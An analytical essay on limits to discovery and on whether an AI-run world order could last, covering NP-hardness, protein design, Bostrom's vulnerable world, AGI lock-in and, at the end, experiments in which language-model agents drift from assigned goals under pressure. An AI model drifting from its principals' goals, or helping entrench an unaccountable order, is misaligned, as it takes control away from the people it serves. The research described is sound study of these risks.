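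Guzey and colleagues raise a more important doubt about studying individual fields. A study of vacuum tubes would also have found diminishing returns, but it would have missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues accept that new fields might make up for old ones, so they also examine the whole economy. They measure progress there by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and machines don't explain, which Guzey and colleagues think is a terrible measure of innovation. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that found the same decline outside the United States, but repeating the method in another country doesn't correct any fault in it.

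In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured new ideas by counting patents instead of inferring them from growth. They linked American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose over the period, as did patents that later inventors built on. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research tended to get about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity stayed fairly steady, while the growth that patents couldn't account for declined.

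Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes an earlier version of these results as evidence that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. If researchers bred better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, Bloom and colleagues would see stagnant yields and conclude that plant research was failing.

Patents are only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues say, and the amount of progress per patent varies. Jones's model is consistent with much of what both groups found. In that model, each new patent brings a smaller percentage improvement, but productivity still rises in proportion to the total stock of patents. The model doesn't explain why the rest of growth declined. If the cause is weak competition or slow adoption, a large increase in AI research would produce many inventions but comparatively little growth.

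### Searching with clues

A lottery is a poor model of how a good engineer searches, because an engineer can learn from partial success. Suppose a lock has 20 dials, each with ten positions. If nothing indicates a correct dial until all 20 are correct, there are 10^20 settings to try, and a machine that tries a billion a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, opening the lock takes at most 200 tries.

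Intelligence helps with the second lock because someone who notices the clicks and understands them can skip nearly all of the search. With the first lock, it only makes the search faster. How much a superintelligence could find therefore depends on how often there is something like a click in nature, such as a design working slightly better when one part of it is right.

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems remain hard no matter how clever the method is. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, is NP-hard.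 For 60 cities there are about 7 × 10^79 routes.

Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the limit applies to a superintelligence too. Faster machines would help little, because if a method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, a computer a million times as fast can handle problems with only about 20 more elements in the same time.

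### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness rules out a method that is always fast and always exact, but it describes only the worst cases, and many of the cases people care about are much easier. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues finished proving which route was the shortest through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The proof took about 136 years of computing time, spread over many processors. A program that looks for good routes without proving they are the shortest had already found that route.

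An answer can also be useful without being perfect. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and other places around the world that they know is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from finding the shortest route.

However, good approximations are not always available. One example is the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition holds if at least one of three yes-or-no choices goes a particular way. Choosing at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven eighths for every list, even among lists whose conditions can all be satisfied together.

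Some problems also seem to be hard in typical cases, and cryptographers look for them. With a well-designed cipher, trying a key that is almost right gives no clue to the correct one. Quantum computers would break some ciphers in current use, but for unstructured guessing they can at best reduce N tries to about √N. Doubling the length of the key cancels that advantage.

### Proteins

Predicting protein shapes is an example of a problem that is hard in general but manageable in nature. In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein couldn't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 shapes, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model with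 two kinds of amino acid on a cubic grid.

Proteins don't break this limit. A chain that kept getting stuck in the wrong shape would be useless or harmful to a cell, so evolution has mostly kept the ones that fold easily. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in 2005, and added that if somebody encoded a hard problem in a protein, the protein would probably misfold. AlphaFold later predicted the easy cases well, scoring a median of 92.4 out of 100 for accuracy in a blind test in 2020. It had learned from known proteins, so its success isn't evidence that it could predict the shape of an arbitrary chain.

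Designers also have the advantage of choosing which problem to solve. Someone who wants a protein that sticks to a virus doesn't need the best possible one and can pick from shapes that fold reliably. Success rates have risen quickly. In 2022, Longxing Cao and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory usually found that fewer than 1 per cent of their designs attached to the intended target. The following year, the laboratory's RFdiffusion system reached 19 per cent on a set of five targets. In 2025, Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported rates from 10 to 100 per cent with BindCraft, depending on the target.

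Raising the success rate from 1 to 19 per cent is worth as much as doing 19 times as many laboratory tests. The gain came from better proposals, and the laboratory work per design stayed the same.

Antibodies are harder to design, because they bind with flexible loops whose shape is difficult to predict. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. By the company's own account, about 16 per cent of the designs worked, but for half of the targets none did. A protein that binds to its target still has to go through trials before it can become a medicine.

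### When the score is wrong

Designing new materials has gone less smoothly, partly because the computer's test is less reliable. In January 2025, researchers at Microsoft published MatterGen, a system that proposes crystals with chosen properties. They requested a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the proposed materials and measured 169, a respectable result for a material designed by computer. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that chemists had first described the compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

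A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, had run into a similar problem. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials in 58 attempts. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none of them was new. In both cases the problem was disorder. In the predicted crystals, each kind of atom had its own fixed place, but in the real material the atoms had swapped places at random, which made it a different substance that was already known.

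A larger search can make such errors worse, because it also finds designs that score too high. Suppose that true quality and the error in the computer's score both follow normal distributions of the same width. On the scale of the earlier table, the highest-scoring of a million designs has a true quality of about 3.4, compared with 4.8 if the test were perfect. For a trillion designs, the figures are about 5.0 and 7.0. The larger search still finds a better design, but the gain in true quality is smaller than the gain in score.

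If the test's errors follow a power law while the designs' true quality is normally distributed, a large enough search picks designs mostly for their errors, and the winner is on average hardly better than a design chosen at random. More computing can't fix this, so someone has to improve the test, usually by making some of the designs and measuring them.

### Whether complexity would limit a superintelligence

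The writer Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that people who expect an intelligence explosion underestimate how quickly problems become harder as they grow. His example was simulating molecules. In one of the standard accurate methods, the number of steps grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. With a million times as much computing power, a chemist could simulate molecules only about seven times as large. If designing better minds is like this, each improvement in intelligence makes only a slightly better successor possible.

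The usual reply is that people face the same limits and have still built computers and aircraft. Finding the best move in Go is NP-hard when the board can be any size, and nobody has solved the standard game. But AlphaGo only had to choose better moves than its opponent, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A superintelligence could likewise use approximations, or replace a design it can't analyse with one it can. It could also look for better methods, since the seventh-power scaling applies to one way of simulating molecules, and other methods are much faster and often accurate enough.

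This reply is convincing as an argument that a machine could greatly outdo human engineers, because no worst-case theorem implies that humans are anywhere near the limit. It gives weaker support for the technology claim, since AlphaGo's victory shows that its moves were better than Lee's, but not how far they were from perfect play.

Naam's argument also can't rest on NP-hardness alone, because nobody has shown that designing a better mind requires exact solutions to the worst cases of an NP-hard problem. The measured returns to AI research are uncertain, but they are better evidence of how hard that task is than any theorem. For other technologies, the most useful evidence would be success rates on targets that researchers named in advance, with failures included. If those rates keep rising as the targets get harder, better judgement is still replacing brute search. If they stall while the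 amount of computing grows, the remaining problems may give less feedback on partial solutions, or the test the computer uses to judge candidates may no longer be good enough.

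## Whether new discoveries would keep upsetting a settled world

New technology has often changed who holds power. Ocean-going ships and the weapons they carried let European states overrun societies in the Americas and Australia. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that technological maturity would end this kind of upheaval, because no new invention could surprise a civilisation that had already made all the major ones.

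He doesn't think the turbulence of past history is strong evidence against this. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. He also expects disruption to slow before maturity, as fewer major inventions remain. He thinks advanced AI would make forecasts so much better that rulers would seldom lose power through a mistake, a drought or an epidemic.

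But new inventions are only one cause of upheaval. MacAskill himself lists others, such as the deaths of rulers, successors with different values, and competition between states. Suppose an order has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, and inventions cause half of that risk. It has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. If invention stops and nothing else changes, that period rises only to 138 years.

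Maturity would also preserve whatever military balance the final technology produced. Many nuclear strategists think the Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when both sides could expect that even after a surprise attack they could retaliate, especially from submarines that the enemy could not find. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses this example and adds that destruction might have the advantage over defence even at maturity. In that case, upheaval could continue without any new inventions.

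### How low the risk would have to be

If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Chance of falling each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

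To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an order needs an annual risk of collapse of about 1 in 10 million. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. A 50 per cent chance over 45 years corresponds to a risk of about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly 150,000 times too high. Other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk of nuclear war has always been very low, but even a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would be 1,000 times too high.

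The requirement is just as demanding for each invention. If one invention a century is important enough to threaten the order, there will be 10,000 of them in a million years, and each can have at most about a 1 in 95,000 chance of bringing the order down.

Nobody can measure such small risks, so any forecast has to allow for several possible hazard rates. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the hazard is 1 in 100 a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the low-hazard case. The average hazard is about 0.9 per cent a year, and a constant hazard at that rate would leave almost no chance of lasting that long. Someone can therefore expect most orders to fall quickly and still take seriously the possibility of a very long-lasting one.

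### When a falling risk is enough

The hazard might also fall over time. MacAskill describes leaders who make it very likely that they will keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A falling hazard isn't enough by itself, because it also has to fall fast enough. Suppose that an order which has survived so far has a risk of 1/(t + 1) of falling in period t. Its chance of surviving n periods is

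1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which falls towards zero. If the risk is instead 1/(t + 1)², the chance is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)),

which always stays above one half.

| Periods survived | Risk of 1/(t + 1) | Risk of 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50.005% |

In general, an order has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks in all future periods add up to a finite total. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, while risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64.

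A risk of 1/(t + 1) in period t would fit a world where discovery never ends but major discoveries become rarer. In the lottery model of invention, suppose researchers test the same number of designs in every period, and one period has already passed when the order begins. The chance that period t produces a new record is then 1/(t + 1). If every record overturns the order, the order's chance of survival falls towards zero over time. If research grows exponentially instead, records keep arriving at a constant rate and the risk doesn't fall.

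A risk of 1/(t + 1)² would fit a world where records become rarer at the same pace and the order gets steadily better at surviving each one. The risk could fall even faster if only a limited number of inventions are dangerous, because they would eventually run out. But a constant risk from any other source would still end the order at some point. An extra risk of one in a million a year, for example, leaves only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

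The same test applies to MacAskill's leaders. If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods are enough to cover a million years. If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of success in each period, they have about a 17 per cent chance of getting through all 17, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with each further period. If the risk of failure instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. So the leaders must become more reliable as the periods become longer.

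### Whether a dominant power could absorb new inventions

If discovery never ends, MacAskill's argument from maturity fails. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an already dominant power could still absorb new inventions. No rival could use them first, and if the dominant power controlled research, it could test each invention before deciding who may have it.

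The lottery model shows how much this could matter. Suppose records arrive with a chance of 1/(t + 1) in each period, but only one record in ten can overturn the order. The order then has about a 41 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 periods. If only one in a hundred can, the chance is about 92 per cent. Both chances eventually fall to zero, but so slowly that it may not matter. If each period is a century, 10,000 periods are a million years.

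The reply is less convincing for discoveries that change what the rulers want. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and new ways of organising institutions, and a government could adopt one of these without realising that it would undermine the existing order. Dominance also doesn't protect a government from an accident in its own laboratories.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

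Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has the following features:

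- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

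He distinguishes several types of vulnerability, mostly by imagining that some fact of nature or technology had been less fortunate.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker |
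| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful actions that add up | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

A technology can be Type 1 even if no single person could use it to destroy civilisation. If anyone could easily destroy a city, hundreds of people might each destroy one. If one attack could kill billions, civilisation would be in danger even if only a few skilled groups could carry it out.

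The development of the atomic bomb is a near example of Type 0. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller also found it unreasonable to expect the atmosphere's nitrogen to ignite. But they called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

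The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they overlooked the effect of lithium-7, and the bomb released almost twice the upper figure. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The mistake is good evidence that experts can leave the largest source of error out of their estimates. It is much weaker evidence that some technology would destroy civilisation, since the atmosphere didn't ignite and the Castle Bravo scientists already knew they were testing a very powerful weapon.

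Rivalry can make even an accident more likely. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and physicists had needed another ten years to find out for certain. Bostrom thinks the Americans might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A dominant power would have no such rival to fear, so it could wait for the answer.

### What the record of safe inventions shows

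Bostrom says people have avoided black balls through luck, not careful policy. The long record of harmless inventions suggests that black balls are rare, but it is less reassuring about many future inventions than about the next one. Suppose every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that before anyone invented anything, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is a black ball is only 1/(N + 2), but the chance of at least one in the next N is nearly a half.

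The starting assumption is very pessimistic, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows that a good record is much better evidence about the next invention than about a period in which AI makes as many inventions as people have made in all of history. Survivors also can't treat the absence of past extinctions as ordinary evidence, because nobody would be left to examine the record after an extinction.

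### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping it everywhere is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports slowing especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Another approach is to change people's motives, but this would do little against Type 1 technologies. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from these technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation. If that number could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the number of people covers only 0.3 of one order, or 5 per cent of the range. With three orders of magnitude,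 it covers 10 per cent.

His other remedies are preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them. To show what policing might require, he imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person each year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would stop states from using the most dangerous technologies. It would also make them police their own citizens, since one state that refused could endanger all the others.

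People might have only days or hours between discovering a vulnerability and facing an attack, so Bostrom argues that the surveillance system might have to exist in advance. He doesn't conclude that the world should build it, because his paper sets aside most of the arguments against it.

If the hypothesis is true, a loosely governed world is unlikely to last at a high level of technology. It would either suffer devastation or come under much tighter control. That somewhat supports the prediction of a dominant order, but it doesn't show that such an order would last.

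### Recipes for ruin and degrees of vulnerability

Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are a more extreme danger than Bostrom's black balls, because they must be simple, cheap and able to end humanity. A technology that killed 15 per cent of people would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation but would not be a recipe for ruin. Nielsen thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would find recipes for ruin.

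Nielsen's main argument is that a deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have learned only its beneficial consequences. This makes it plausible that faster discovery will bring new dangers, but doesn't establish whether any of them will be both cheap and able to end humanity. Nielsen admits that people's intuitions on this depend heavily on their expertise, and that a few examples rarely change those intuitions.

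He also thinks vulnerability is a matter of degree. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not wipe out humanity. By 1960, they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Since then, he argues, biotechnology has put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. The world's vulnerability depends on its institutions as well as its technology. For example, only nine states have nuclear weapons partly because governments control the material needed to make them.

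The hazard rate fits this view well, because it can rise or fall with each new technology or institution. Nielsen adds that no civilisation can solve the problem of safety permanently, and that even AI systems that had replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. If he is right, a lasting order would have to keep reducing its risks quickly enough for their total over time to stay finite.

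### Whether defences would keep up

One objection to the urn is that people also invent defences. Nielsen's example is fire. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, building rules and ways to detect fires. Matches are still dangerous, but people have made the world around them safer. Aviation deaths per passenger have also fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

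But fires and air crashes happen often enough for people to learn from them, and each one does limited damage. Airlines also have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes, because customers notice them at once. Nielsen points out that markets do much worse when harm appears late or falls on other people, as it did with asbestos and air pollution. Governments can sometimes correct this, as they did when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals through the Montreal Protocol. A technology that could devastate civilisation on its first use might leave no time for this kind of learning.

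The urn also leaves out the order of discovery, which could matter a great deal. Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2 per cent annual risk of devastation until a defence is ready. The total risk is about 33 per cent if the defence takes 20 years, about 4 per cent if it takes two, and zero if it comes first.

Bostrom accepts this objection. He suggests a better version of the urn, in which a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour and elastic bands connect some of the balls. Researchers can then choose to develop protective technologies first, even if every technology will arrive eventually.

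In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years at more than one in three. Whether it would shorten the dangerous period depends on why defences take time. If the slow part is inventing them, AI might cut a 20-year wait to two years. If the slow part is installing them in every building or persuading every government to cooperate, the wait could still be close to 20 years, while new dangers arrived much faster.

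### The risk of tyranny

Preventive policing could itself cause a disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance would help despots suppress rebellions, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If its rulers adopted a harmful ideology, they might never let anyone show that a different system would work better.

This is a serious problem for his argument, because people could recover from many of the disasters he counts as devastation. A world that lost 15 per cent of its population might rebuild within a few generations, whereas a tyranny that could watch everyone might last much longer. Reducing the risk of a temporary disaster could be a mistake if it increased the risk of a permanent one.

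Errors would also harm many innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

Bostrom suggests dividing control of the surveillance system so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it, and limiting each official to the information needed for a decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might keep a worse one from being built in a panic. Nielsen shares the concern about tyranny and wants protections that don't depend on trusting those in charge. One of his examples is a physical test that lets nuclear inspectors check a claim without learning the secrets behind it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance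 system on such principles.

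## Whether one dominant order could last

Bostrom defined a singleton most fully in a 2006 paper, as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a dictatorship. By definition, a singleton can deal with the threats it faces now, but that doesn't mean it could keep doing so for a million years.

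Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that it could, given artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, so their argument doesn't need superintelligence. It has three steps:

- People could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
- They could build AI-run institutions that competently pursue those goals until something outside stops them.
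- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is technologically feasible, not what people are likely to do. The full text of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) treats the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption as solid, but expresses less certainty that AI would adopt the intended goals and keep them. It identifies no credible objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift.

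They are most confident that an institution could last a few million years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if it had to. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, and that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20 per cent.

### Why earlier regimes fell

No state has lasted even a hundredth of a million years. Finnveden and colleagues list the main reasons, and argue that each could disappear.

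| Cause of collapse or change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI doesn't age, and medicine might end human ageing |
| New technology and social organisation | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could control new inventions, or inventions could run out |
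| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so a cure for ageing would do little to prolong the rule of a dictator who still depended on human generals.

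Foreign countries can also undermine a regime without attacking it. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. People living under a world government would have no other country to compare theirs with.

The list is a good reason not to treat past instability as proof that stability is impossible. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't exhaustive, and even a small risk from other causes matters over a million years. Suppose the four causes account for 99.9 per cent of a 1 per cent annual risk of collapse. Removing them all would leave a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the order would still almost certainly collapse within a million years.

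### Preserving a goal

Writing preserves only a small part of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology invented last year. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, then start one and ask it whenever an unforeseen question came up. These minds might be emulations, which are working digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders.

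The stored data would have to survive. Finnveden calculated the odds using a published error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits a day. At that rate, a single bit would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years. But if the computer stores each bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) has about a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting that long without an error. Keeping all five copies in each of five places, to guard against accidents such as earthquakes, raises the storage needed to 25 times the original. Storing all of a civilisation's data this way would be a heavy burden, but storing a few crucial minds would be a small one.

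The same principle applies to whole copies of a mind or an archive. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies, each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and the institution compares them at the end of the year and repairs any that differ from the majority. It loses the original only if at least six copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

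C(11, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(11 − k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. The sum is about 4 × 10^-10 a year, or roughly 0.04 per cent over a million years. The last column of the table adds a 1 in a million annual chance of an event that corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance that a majority fails in a year | Risk over a million years | With a shared failure of 10^-6 a year |
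|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 × 10^-5 | 99.995% | 99.998% |
| 7 | 3 × 10^-7 | 29% | 74% |
| 11 | 4 × 10^-10 | 0.04% | 63% |
| 21 | 3 × 10^-17 | 0.000000003% | 63% |

Adding copies quickly makes the risk that they all fail independently negligible, but it doesn't protect against a single cause that corrupts them all. The argument for a lasting order therefore depends on how rare such shared failures are. To meet the earlier standard of about 1 in 10 million a year, at most one in 100,000 of the corruptions that affect a copy could also affect the others.

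Natural disasters are one possible common cause. Ord has estimated their existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 10^-6 a year, as in the table. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much safer than people are. It wouldn't catch biological diseases, and with nuclear power or enough stored energy it could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption. This seems right for known natural disasters, but it is less reassuring about a flaw in software that every copy runs, or an order from the top to change every copy.

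### Getting AI to pursue it

A stored goal has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Human officials also want status, comfort and survival, which can conflict with their institution's purpose. AI systems might serve that purpose more reliably, because designers could give them fewer competing desires and test them in thousands of simulated crises. Designers might also learn to read the systems' reasoning directly.

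Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a chosen goal reliably, which is the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it:

- Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution wouldn't have to control systems far more intelligent than their supervisors.
- The AI could be slow and expensive, because the institution could forbid faster rivals.
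- The AI's goals wouldn't have to match the founders' goals exactly. The founders might prefer one imperfect transfer to an endless series of them from one human generation to the next.

These points are reasonable for an institution that already controls the world and has plenty of time, but they don't help a company or government that is racing to build the first such system. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world. A lasting order might still follow, but nobody would have chosen its goals.

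### How a goal can drift when the data are intact

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent the program from changing its goals because of what it learns. An AI system that runs an institution has to learn new facts and adjust its habits to new circumstances. If its goals are stored in a separate file that learning doesn't change, keeping copies of that file solves most of the problem. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AI.

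Even an unchanged goal can take on a new meaning. Suppose a system's goal is to preserve democracy, and the population comes to include digital people who can copy themselves a million times before an election. The system then has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. Two systems with the same instructions could decide differently if they learned about the world in a different order.

Forethought's report proposes several remedies for drift in an institution's AI systems. The institution could often reset them to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For work that takes long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them discuss it. If a fair summary of what the successor wants would horrify the original, the successor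 has probably drifted.

Majority votes remove drift that affects each copy independently. If each of 11 judges has a 1 per cent chance of a random error, the chance that most of them are wrong is the same 4 × 10^-10 as before. But suppose a flawed argument has a 60 per cent chance of convincing each judge. A majority of 11 then accepts it about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. Voting makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the judges share the weakness that makes the argument convincing.

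Suppose an order exists to create as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI researchers finds an argument that a new kind of digital mind would be twice as happy for the same amount of energy. The argument is wrong, but no AI in this civilisation can detect the error. Every copy, including the original, would approve the change, and the order would spend its resources on something worthless while believing that it had kept its goal.

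A sufficiently cautious institution could limit inquiry, for example by forbidding its AI systems to study ethics or anything else that might change their values. It could even stop all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues include these options because they help to show that stability is feasible, but they hope few institutions would choose them. But engineering raises philosophical questions too, such as whether a new kind of mind is conscious or how much risk is acceptable. A ban strict enough to exclude every dangerous argument might therefore also block the engineering needed to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

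Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. That is modest confidence in a step on which the others depend. They also warn that repeated resets could seriously wrong AI systems that have interests of their own.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles that pressured it to pursue the other goal, without directly ordering it to switch. They ran each test with 20 random variations and scored how far the agent drifted from its assigned goal, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift).

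When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. After 30 simulated quarters, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Telling the agents to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily before switching to their main goal of low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept investing correctly in all 240 of its runs, even after up to 64 quarters, although it sometimes failed to sell some of the old stocks.

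To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier work with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. The more meaningless replies the agents' history contained, the more they drifted. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

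In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-market test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a strongly worded goal, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The experimenters then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue that run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test that also included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full recovery.

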